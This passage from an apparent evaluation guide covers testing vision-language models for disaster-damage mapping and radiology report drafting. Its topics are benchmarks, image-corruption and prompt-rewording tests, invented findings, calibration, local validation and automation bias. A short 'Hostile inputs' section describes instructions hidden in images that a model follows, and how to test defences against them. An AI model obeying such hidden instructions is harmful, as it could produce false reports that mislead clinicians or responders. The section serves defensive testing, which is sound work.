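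### What the disaster benchmarks found

Researchers have published several public test sets for disaster images. The results below are for general models without extra training on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Images | Selected result |
|---|---|---|
| DisasterVQA | 1,395 photographs, mostly from the ground | GPT-4.1-mini: 91% on yes/no questions, 83% on open questions |
| DisasterInsight | Satellite images from xBD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 81% on building damage |
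| DisasterM3 | 26,988 satellite images from 36 disasters | GPT-4.1: 42% on multiple-choice tasks |
| DisasterVLG | 1.24 million social media images, about 38,000 of them for testing | GPT-5: 78% on multiple-choice questions |
| LADI v2 | 9,963 photographs from low-flying aircraft | GPT-4o: F1 of 0.66 for damaged buildings and 0.18 for damaged roads |

The scores are not comparable because the questions differ so much in difficulty. In DisasterM3, GPT-4.1 chose the right number of damaged buildings 25.5% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The wrong options were only 20% or 40% away from the true count, so a model could fail this test and still give a district total that is accurate enough for an initial assessment of a disaster.

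Models also counted poorly in DisasterVQA, averaging about 58% on open questions about how many people or assets were exposed. In DisasterInsight, even the models with extra training chose the right response priority less than 40% of the time. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B judged damage correctly for 64% of buildings, compared with 73% for the 8B version. Extra training on the benchmark's own data raised the 8B version to 89%.

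Scheele and colleagues tested whether an agency needs a VLM. On the 2023 disasters, their own classifier matched or beat GPT-4o in 5 of 12 categories. It was much faster and worked offline, while GPT-4o's online service often timed out on large photographs. For a fixed question such as "does this photograph show flooding?", a small classifier is worth including in the test.

Most of the models in these comparisons are outdated. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and Alibaba has replaced Qwen2.5-VL. Newer models do better on at least some tasks. In *DisasterBench* (2026), which uses drone images, GPT-5 scored about 85% and GPT-4o 73%. Progress is less clear in *Decoding the Disaster* (2026), where the newer but much smaller Qwen3.6-27B performed about as well overall as GPT-4o. On infrastructure damage, both had scores of only about 0.60 for agreement with the reference labels.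 Gemini had produced those labels, and experts had partly checked them. A buyer can therefore use the old scores to choose which tasks to test, but not to estimate what a current model can do.

### Why a public benchmark cannot replace local data

Even a current score would not measure what the buyer needs to know. LADI v2 covers only the United States and has relatively few images from California because the state often manages without federal flights. DisasterVQA relies on published images, many from social media, where dramatic scenes are more common than subtle damage. Al-Mohannadi and colleagues say their scores should not be taken as a sign that a model is ready for use. Cioppa and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which no method performed strongly across different regions.

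A benchmark score also doesn't measure how the product's own prompts and image resizing affect the model's answers, and the next version of the model may have trained on the benchmark's public answers.

A county can use public benchmarks to reject weak products before it pays for a local test. It can start building that test between disasters by matching its photographs from the last flood with the inspection records for the same houses. If it finds 300 badly damaged houses in those records, it can measure the model's sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points for similar floods and houses.

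## Testing robustness to poor images, changed wording and attack

A drafting tool can do well on a hospital's clear X-rays and fail on one taken at a bedside while the patient was moving. Testers look for such failures by changing the image or the question and comparing the model's answers before and after. The results can help a provider show compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act and can cover part of the robustness element in the FDA's discussion paper.

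High accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to robustness. MBZUAI's *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025) describes tests of contrastive medical models on degraded images, including blurred retinal photographs and noisy X-rays. Errors more than doubled on average, and some of the models that did best on clean images did worse than simpler models on noisy images.

### Building a corruption test

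A corruption test degrades images in controlled steps and measures how much the model's performance drops. The tester first lists what degrades images where people will use the model.

| Use | Degradations to simulate | Result to score |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports on X-rays and CT scans | Patient movement, poor exposure, streaks around metal implants on CT | Sensitivity to each urgent finding |
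| Mapping disaster damage | Smoke, haze, night, heavy compression for a weak connection | Sensitivity to collapsed buildings |
| Screening bridge photographs | Glare, dirt or water on the lens, poor focus | Sensitivity to cracks above a stated width |

Koddenbrock and colleagues had GPT-4o read a description of the setting and choose corruptions from a fixed list. In ten runs for each of six settings, it regularly chose brightness, contrast and rotation, and it added clouds for satellite images. This is a quick way to start, but the people who take the photographs should check the result, because GPT-4o could not choose a problem missing from the list.

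The next step is to decide how severe each degradation should be. For *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked at increasingly degraded images and marked one level at which the diagnostic features were still intact and another at which diagnosis was difficult but possible. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used software that measures how similar the degraded image is to the original. The software is cheaper, but blur that hides the thin edge of a small pneumothorax may barely change the similarity score. A hospital should therefore have radiologists set the levels.

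Images that nobody could read belong in a separate test, where the right response is to ask for a better image.

How harsh a test is also depends on whether the tester degrades the image before or after the model's software resizes it. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) degraded images before resizing. If the software then shrinks a photograph to a fifth of its width, a blur 5 pixels wide becomes 1 pixel wide. Adding the same 5-pixel blur after resizing would make it five times as wide relative to the image.

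Some degradations need a physical model. Yara (2026), in *HorusEye*, simulated fog with a standard equation for the brightness of each pixel $x$:

$$I_{\text{fog}}(x) = I(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1-t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $I(x)$ is the original brightness, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $\beta$ its density and $d(x)$ the distance from the camera. Distant objects fade most, so the far houses in a street photograph disappear first. In a drone photograph taken from directly above, everything is at a similar distance and fades about equally. Fog simulated for street scenes is therefore unsuitable for testing a damage map.

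The tester then runs the model on the same images, with the same prompt, under every combination of degradation and severity, and records the results for each combination in one cell of a table.

### Average, relative and worst-case loss

Let $A_0$ be the model's score on clean images and $A_{c,s}$ its score with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The loss in one cell is $\Delta_{c,s} = A_0 - A_{c,s}$. For $C$ corruptions at $S$ severities each:

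$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c,s}\Delta_{c,s} \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{average loss}}{A_0} \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{c,s}\Delta_{c,s}$$

The following invented results are for a damage-mapping model that finds 90% of collapsed buildings in clean images.

| Condition | Sensitivity, mild | Sensitivity, severe |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 88% | 82% |
| Haze | 89% | 86% |
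| Motion blur | 88% | 84% |
| Dirt on the lens | 90% | 87% |
| Low light | 86% | 36% |

Sensitivity falls by an average of 8.4 percentage points, a relative loss of 9.3%. The average is still 81.6%, so the model would meet an average pass mark of 80%. In severe low light, however, sensitivity falls by 54 points and the model misses 64 of every 100 collapsed buildings. A rescue agency that works at night needs to see that result before it decides how to use the model.

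Real models can fail in the same way. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models under six kinds of image degradation. Qwen2-VL answered 99% of questions correctly on clean images and at least 87% under five of the six, including blur, glare and compression. In the most severe low light, its accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

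In a large table of results, some cells will look bad by chance alone, so the tester should repeat the test for the worst cell with new images before acting on the result.

Dividing the loss by $A_0$ can also hide how little the model still gets from the image. Saxena and colleagues instead divide the loss by the accuracy that the image adds:

$$\text{share of visual benefit lost} = \frac{\Delta_{c,s}}{A_0 - A_{\text{no image}}}$$

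If a model scores 90% with the images and 60% without them, a loss of 15 points is only 17% of its score but half of what the images contributed.

Testing one degradation at a time can miss combined effects. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four older open models with blurred images, unreliable retrieved documents, or both. For every model, the two problems together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. A disaster agency could add a few realistic combinations to its table, such as smoke at night.

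### What the main benchmarks found

*MedFM-Robust* covers 40 kinds of image degradation, 28 of them specific to types of medical image, such as metal streaks on CT. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on questions about clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on degraded ones. The medical models lost less than 8 points, and MedGemma lost only 3.1. General models are not always fragile, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points, from a lower starting accuracy of 50.0%.

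Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Cui and colleagues report that blur, the most harmful degradation for these questions, lowered scores by around 8 points. But the losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma alone are enough to make the average loss across all five models at least 9 points. The two results probably cover different models or severities. A tester who sees a drop as large as Gemini's should check whether the model gave wrong answers or refused to answer.

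Locating findings was much less robust. After extra training for the task, MedGemma drew a sufficiently accurate box around 65.4% of findings in clean images and 22.3% in degraded ones. MedGemma 1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. A drafting tool that marks its findings on the X-ray may therefore describe a finding correctly but draw the box in the wrong place. Image captions' scores on BLEU, which measures word overlap, hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the findings stayed correct.

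*VLM-RobustBench*, by Saxena and colleagues, tests models on everyday photographs and exam-style questions under 133 degraded conditions. On the everyday photographs, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine open models by an average of 1.6 points, while mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. The small effect of darkness seems to conflict with Qwen2-VL's collapse in low light, but the researchers in each study chose their own severity levels, so "severe" may describe very different images.

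Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the mild degradations lowered scores on the everyday photographs by no more than one point. Changes such as enlarging or warping the image caused the largest losses, up to 34 points, and turning it upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points. A hospital or drone team should therefore check what its own software does to an image before the model receives it.

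In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) used 200 images each of brain MRI, retinal scans and chest X-rays, half of them normal. They added noise, movement, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation, either at a weaker level that left the images readable or at a stronger one that made them impossible to diagnose.

| Image type | Average accuracy, clean | Relative loss, weak artefacts | Unreadable images flagged |
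|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal scan | 60.2% | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | 10.5% | 11.5% |

The losses look modest partly because the models started not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The low rate of flagging is more worrying, because a model that diagnoses an unreadable scan gives staff no reason to repeat it. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of extremely noisy MRI images when the prompt let it answer freely, but only 5.1% when the prompt made it choose a category such as "diseased" or "normal". A product with a fixed list of answers should therefore include "image unreadable".

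To simulate emergency images, Yara added fog and smoke to 3,811 everyday photographs and asked models to locate a described person. The score was the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.64 to 0.57 in both fog and smoke. It fell to 0.40 in a "thermal" condition, but those images were ordinary photographs converted to grey, which also removed clues such as the colour of a person's coat. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models perform with real thermal cameras. The test did not measure how well models find damaged buildings.

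Most of these models are outdated, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested newer models on spatial and physical reasoning with increasingly noisy images. At the highest noise level, Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1.

Some kinds of poor image cause larger losses, even in newer models. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), strong blur reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success rate at operating household devices from 55.0% to 38.5%. Blur hides small labels and edges that noise may leave visible, and it can hide a crack in a girder just as easily.

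### Rewording, repeating and negating the question

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients, each with one of two kinds of tumour confirmed by pathology. The models could choose either diagnosis or answer "unsure". The researchers then reworded the prompt, swapped the order in which it named the two diagnoses, or reversed the order of the image slices. None of these changes should affect the diagnosis.

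The table gives the share of patients for whom the answer changed. Each range covers two types of MRI scan.

| Model | Prompt reworded | Diagnoses swapped | Slices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6–9% | 6–11% | 6–14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–11% | 7–11% | 11–21% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 6–9% | 14–17% | 8–17% |
| MedGemma-27B | 19–28% | 59–68% | 24–49% |

MedGemma's answers changed the most, even though it is a medical model. Swapping the order of the diagnoses in the prompt changed its answer for more than half the patients, which suggests that the order often affected the answer more than the scan did.

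The same model can look robust in one test and fragile in another, so MedGemma models still need to be tested with changed wording even though they lose less performance on degraded images.

Some answers can change even when the prompt stays the same, so the tester should first run the original prompt several times. If 4% of answers change between identical runs and 9% change after rewording, the new wording accounts for roughly 5 percentage points.

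Negation needs its own test. A tester can ask both "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is this X-ray free of pneumothorax?" about each X-ray, and the correct answers are always opposites. If half of the X-rays show a pneumothorax, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on each question but never gets both right for the same X-ray. The tester should therefore count a pair as correct only if both answers are right.

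Irrelevant information in the prompt can also change the answer. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 open models rate the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. For the same images, adding that they came from a world-class institution raised the ratings by 17% on average, and adding that they came from an old device lowered them by 15%. A hospital whose software adds the scanner's name or the referring clinic to the prompt should test the model with and without those details.

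### Checking whether the model uses the image

The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the image. Saxena and colleagues found that images added an average of 46.7 points to the models' accuracy on questions about everyday photographs but only 11.9 on exam-style questions. A high score on questions that a model can answer without the image is weak evidence that it can read images.

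Another method is to swap the image for one with a different correct answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) selects replacements that look similar to the original, so the model has to detect the relevant difference. But even similar X-rays differ in many ways, so if the model changes its answer about whether a pneumothorax is present, for example, it may be responding to some other difference between the images.

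Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by erasing only the finding. Software filled in 219 lesions, such as polyps and tumours, with something resembling healthy tissue. As a control, it also made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The model then answered the same question about both versions, for example "Is there a polyp?" The main score is

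$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{no finding or refer} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{no finding or refer} \mid \text{control edit})$$

where "refer" means passing the case to a clinician. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always says "yes" scores 0, and so does one that always says "no".

In late October 2026, Gurram tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions, and their ESG scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Cautious prompts, more reasoning and higher image resolution did not solve the problem in the three models he tested further.

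The control edit prevents a misleading ranking. The older model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 5.5% of the erased lesions, fewer than any of the nine newer models, because it denied almost everything. It answered correctly for only 14% of the images in which the lesion was still present.

The headline figures probably overstate the problem, because erasing a lesion can leave other signs of disease. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Their readings suggested that the erasures had worked only in colonoscopy, so the colonoscopy result is more reliable. The newer models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, which is a high rate.

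Khoramfar and colleagues left out every MRI slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, so the correct answer was "unsure". They did not edit the remaining slices. On one type of scan, GPT-5.4 still named a tumour type for 27% of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 59% and MedGemma for 76%. On the other type, the rates were 10%, 22% and 28% respectively.

### Invented findings and confidence

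Testing on healthy images measures invented findings more directly, because nobody has to erase anything. Each question in Gurram's test named a possible finding, and the nine newer models reported it in 9% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 31% (GPT-6.1 Sol) of 288 images without lesions. Naming the finding may have encouraged a "yes", so a hospital should also count invented findings in drafts that the model writes from a neutral prompt.

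Testers should count invented details and hedged wording separately. Yara's automatic score adds points for invented details and for words such as "definitely", and subtracts points for phrases such as "appears to be". By this measure, the older model BLIP-2 got worse on grey images and Gemini got better. But a model could improve its score by hedging an invented detail, such as writing "there appears to be a survivor" about an empty room. A rescue team would still go there.

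A model's confidence should fall as images get worse. One simple measure is the gap between the two:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If blur reduces accuracy from 80% to 55% but average confidence only from 85% to 83%, overconfidence rises from 5 to 28 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found this pattern of confidence remaining high as accuracy fell. They measured confidence by how often a model gave the same answer over repeated runs. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to detect errors on bad images, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

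A more accurate model does not necessarily have more reliable confidence scores. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), a test on brain MRI, Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model overall but stated the highest confidence when it was wrong. A hospital that wants to send uncertain cases to a second radiologist needs to know whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. To check this, a tester can repeatedly pick one right and one wrong answer at random and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. A result near 50% means the confidence score is useless for this purpose.

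A model given an "I don't know" option may use it too rarely or too often. Hao and Floresca took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. When its performance had fallen to what a model could achieve by always giving the most common answer, MedGemma still chose a diagnosis or a yes/no answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the type of degradation. Some of those answers may have been justified, since a few images could still be readable at that point. Another model, Ovis, chose "I don't know" for nearly every clean image in two of the three datasets, so the test needs clean images as well as degraded ones.

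If a separate VLM is used to reject poor images before diagnosis, it needs testing too. In tests by Ouaari and colleagues, heavy pixelation lowered the models' quality ratings by an average of 21%, but some models rated degraded mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker may alter an image, for example by hiding an instruction in it that the model follows. The risk depends on where the images come from. A hospital controls its own scanners but also receives files from outside, and a disaster agency that collects photographs from social media accepts images from anyone.

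Medical models can be vulnerable to misleading text even without a sophisticated attack. Khoramfar and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical models tended to follow clues inserted in the text instead of relying on the image. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) tested medical VLMs with misleading or contradictory combinations of images and text. It also introduced a family of open models, trained on carefully filtered medical and general data, that resisted the attacks better and remained competitive on ordinary tasks.

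Judging a defence means checking both that the model resists hidden instructions and that it can still read the writing it needs. A model that ignored all writing in an image would resist hidden instructions, but it would also miss the "L" or "R" that marks the side of the body on an X-ray. Saxena and colleagues cite another defence, which trains the vision encoder on images that researchers have altered to cause errors. Training against known attacks may not protect against a new type.

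A tester can compare the model's answers to each image with and without the hostile content and count how often a correct answer changes to the one the attacker wants. The average loss from blur or noise does not predict this rate, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. The result for the most successful attack therefore matters more than the average. Specialists should run these tests on a copy of the product that is not connected to patient records or dispatch systems.

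The product's design can also limit the damage from a hidden instruction. If a drafting tool can only write text for a radiologist to check, the instruction might make it write a false report, but cannot make it order a scan or send out patient data.

### How well artificial damage predicts failures in use

Some evidence from real images supports testing models on artificially corrupted ones. Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with retinal photographs that were already of poor quality when doctors took them. Most models were again less accurate on the partly obscured photographs than on clear ones. The Claude models also became more likely to report disease, as they had on chest X-rays with artificial artefacts.

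In the work after Hurricane Helene, most of the classifier's damage labels for one shrunken drone image changed when it processed the image at full resolution. A test with shrunken images could have revealed this weakness before the storm.

The size of the loss is much harder to predict. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points on the artificially degraded images in *MedFM-Robust*, but its accuracy on poor retinal photographs was 41% lower than on clear ones. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed and the poor photographs came from different patients, who may have been harder to diagnose. Artificial tests can also understate a model's ability to spot unusable images. MedGemma flagged 78% of the real retinal photographs that were too poor to diagnose, far above the average flagging rates for artificial artefacts.

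Many failures have nothing to do with image quality. Gurram trained his own small model on images with erased lesions, and it wrongly reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions in his main test. But on chest X-rays from a new source, it missed all 48 pneumothoraces. He traced the failure mainly to the first stage of training, which had included only four images with a pneumothorax. After he retrained the model with more examples, it found 53 of 100 in new patients. Blurring or darkening the original test images would not have exposed this gap or the misplaced building outlines in Florida.

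A large drop in performance in a corruption test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a small drop is only weak evidence that the model will work well in practice. Hospitals can check their simulations using repeat X-rays, which staff often take a few minutes after one that is too blurred. A hospital can use the second image to get the reference answer for the first, then compare the model's errors on real blur with its errors on artificial blur.

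## Checking the model with local data and staff

A regulator or supplier tests a product on other hospitals' patients, scanners and computer systems. Even if that test is sound, a hospital still needs to know whether the installed product receives the right images, works on local patients and helps its own radiologists.

Most US health systems evaluate outside AI tools before deploying them. In a survey that UPMC Enterprises (2026) published in August, 92% of organisations did so, but their methods ranged from formal protocols to informal trials. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, reports that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on local data and 44% had tested it for bias.

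### Four steps to routine use

A hospital can introduce a drafting tool in four steps to find the most obvious failures before the tool affects any patient. The Coalition for Health AI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) recommends much the same order.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective run on past local cases | Missed findings and false alarms on the hospital's own scanners and patients | Problems with live data, and how staff react |
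| Shadow deployment | Delays, missing data and the real mix of cases | Whether drafts change radiologists' decisions |
| Supervised use with sampling | Errors in signed reports, and time saved | Very rare errors, and habits that take months to form |
| Routine use | Rare failures and changes over time | What would have happened without the tool |

For the retrospective run, the hospital should use the installed product with its own settings, not the supplier's demonstration version. Suppose the supplier reports a sensitivity of 90% for pneumothorax, but the tool finds only 80 of 100 local cases. The 95% confidence interval for local sensitivity is 71% to 87%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The hospital should find out what the 20 missed cases have in common before going further.

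Testing a tool on archived data can make it look better than it is, because the patient records are already complete. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a shadow deployment that exposed this problem at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the US. For 11 weeks in 2024, software searched a model's draft reports for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. It raised six alarms about patients it should have excluded, because their location and earlier reports had reached the electronic record late. A retrospective test would probably have missed this fault.

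The Northwestern test also shows how slowly evidence about urgent findings accumulates. Among 97,651 X-rays, only 33 showed a pneumothorax of the kind the software was looking for. It flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 85%). The test compared the flags with radiologists' final reports, some of which may have started from the same model's drafts, since the hospitals were trying out drafting and flagging at the same time.

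Flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists alerted the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Nobody saw the flags, so the test could not show how much sooner patients would have received treatment.

In supervised use, a few trained radiologists work with the drafts on live cases, and a colleague rereads a random sample of the X-rays without seeing the drafts. The sample should include reports that the radiologist signed without changing the draft, because these are the most likely to contain an unnoticed error. If the colleague finds no urgent errors in 100 of them, the true rate could still be about 3%. Routine use should begin only if the results meet limits the hospital set beforehand.

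A county can test a damage-mapping model in the same order, first on images of its last flood and then silently during the next storm, while assessors work as usual. Since the next storm may be years away, an exercise with old images and a realistic network connection is a reasonable substitute. A bridge owner can run the model on each set of photographs after the inspector has filed the report, so the output cannot influence the findings.

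### What health bodies ask of hospitals

Professional and international health bodies advise hospitals on these checks, but their advice is voluntary and does not set a minimum accuracy.

The most specific advice for radiology comes from the ACR, whose Council approved its first practice parameter on AI at its 2026 annual meeting, according to the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. ACR parameters normally take effect on 1 October of the year of approval. The version that went to the Council, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, recommends these steps:

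- agree on acceptable performance before the test, with measures suited to the local patient groups;
- test on local images from different scanners and of varying quality;
- train users again after each new version or change of intended use;
- log when users accept, reject or override the output;
- decide who has the authority to take the tool offline.

The ACR also recommends additional oversight for VLMs and other tools that the FDA has not regulated, possibly including review by the hospital's research ethics board. It describes the parameter as educational, not as a legal standard of care. A court could still consider it, since a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona case described professional standards as useful in determining a doctor's duty.

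The Council version states that foundation models that produce complete image interpretations are not on the US market for patient care. This is now out of date, as Mosaic's petition to the FDA concerns companies that already sell them.

Since June 2024, the American College of Radiology (ACR) has offered recognition to imaging sites through its ARCH-AI programme. Sites attest that local experts assess each model on local data, that users receive training and that someone monitors performance, according to the ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*. They also register for Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI results with findings extracted from radiologists' reports. This comparison is less informative for tools that draft those reports. If a radiologist accepts a draft that omits a pneumothorax, the report matches the AI result and the registry records no problem.

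The ACR plans to replace ARCH-AI with formal accreditation in "approximately 2027", according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. The Council still has to approve the plan, and Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* gives spring 2027 as the expected date.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group, jointly issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents local conditions. It also advises them to check for bias on their own patients, train users for their particular roles, and monitor a tool more often if it influences clinical decisions than if it is used for administration.

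In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. It certifies how an organisation manages AI and does not validate individual products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, says it was the first health network to earn the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026).

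In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance for governments, developers and healthcare providers on large multimodal models, a category that includes VLMs. WHO warns about automation bias and recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release. The guidance is more useful to a health ministry than to a hospital that needs a test procedure.

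Cost is a serious obstacle to all of these checks. US practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and the American College of Radiology told the FDA in February 2026 that small practices will have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. Small practices that use the same product could pool their test cases to share the work, but each would still need to check its own data connections.

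### Radiologists working from AI drafts

Much of this guidance relies on a person to catch the model's errors. CHAI's risk tool, for example, rates human oversight as low-risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Federal agencies must also provide oversight and training for high-impact uses. Whether this protects patients depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

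Three studies measured radiologists' work with and without drafts. Huang and colleagues compared live reports before and after radiologists began using the Northwestern model. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without a small VLM. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used simulated drafts, half of which contained one to three deliberate errors.

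| Study | Readers and cases | Average time without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 12 radiologists for chest and 15 for other X-rays; 11,980 reports with drafts and 11,980 without | 189 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 radiologists, 296 patients | 148 seconds | 121 seconds |
| *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* | 3 radiologists, simulated drafts | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |

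The time savings are fairly consistent, at 16% to 24%, although the Northwestern estimate is imprecise, at 29 seconds give or take 21. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports a similar figure for Cognita's chest X-ray model, an 18% gain in efficiency in the company's preliminary internal data.

The evidence on safety is weaker. At Northwestern, colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without. But the corrections include only errors that someone noticed, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was only fair. In the Chinese study, reports written with drafts had higher average quality scores (4.36 against 4.12). But a senior radiologist revised every report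 before it reached a doctor, so the study does not support letting junior radiologists sign drafts alone.

The study with deliberate errors comes closest to testing whether radiologists catch mistakes. It found no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors, but it had only three readers and could easily have missed a real difference.

The source of the time savings also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI that detects findings saved time only on X-rays it classified as normal. Reading time for those fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, while X-rays with findings took as long as before. Faster reading is desirable if the X-ray is normal, but an X-ray with a pneumothorax that the AI missed would be in the same group.

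### What happens when the AI is wrong

In experiments on automation bias, researchers give radiologists advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often the radiologists follow it. Many of these experiments use mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which found the largest effect described here. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

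| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A model's missed findings may be especially hard for staff to correct. In a study led by Yan Chen, ten readers examined 60 mammogram cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they examined those images slightly less closely when using the tool. But they were better with the tool than without it at dismissing healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged.

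In the earlier example, the drafter omits 10% of findings, and radiologists working alone would miss 8%. If radiologists wrongly delete 1% of the drafter's correct findings, using the drafter reduces missed findings only if they overlook fewer than 71% of its omissions. Readers in Chen's study overlooked about 61% of the cancers their tool missed. At that rate, the signed reports would lack 7% of findings, slightly less than the 8% radiologists would miss alone. Mammograms chosen for an experiment are a poor guide to everyday chest X-rays, so a hospital needs to measure what share of the drafter's omissions its own radiologists overlook.

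Some results are more reassuring. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. False alarms strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often the most experienced called a scan unremarkable. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

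VLM drafts could cause more automation bias than marks on an image, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should. A study of ten readers, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, provides some support for this. Well-written explanations from language models helped readers accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely on wrong advice.

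### The Swedish screening trial

A randomised trial that follows patients afterwards provides stronger evidence than these experiments, because it can also reveal diseases that everyone missed at first. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports such a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The software marked suspicious areas on mammograms and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

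Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The trial is good evidence that radiologists and AI can do better together in practice, despite automation bias. However, it tested a detection system with fixed outputs, not a VLM, so it does not show that drafted reports are safe. A group of hospitals could use the same design to test a drafting tool by randomly assigning X-rays to be reported with or without drafts, then checking patients' later scans and diagnoses for missed findings.

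### Ways to reduce automation bias and what they cost

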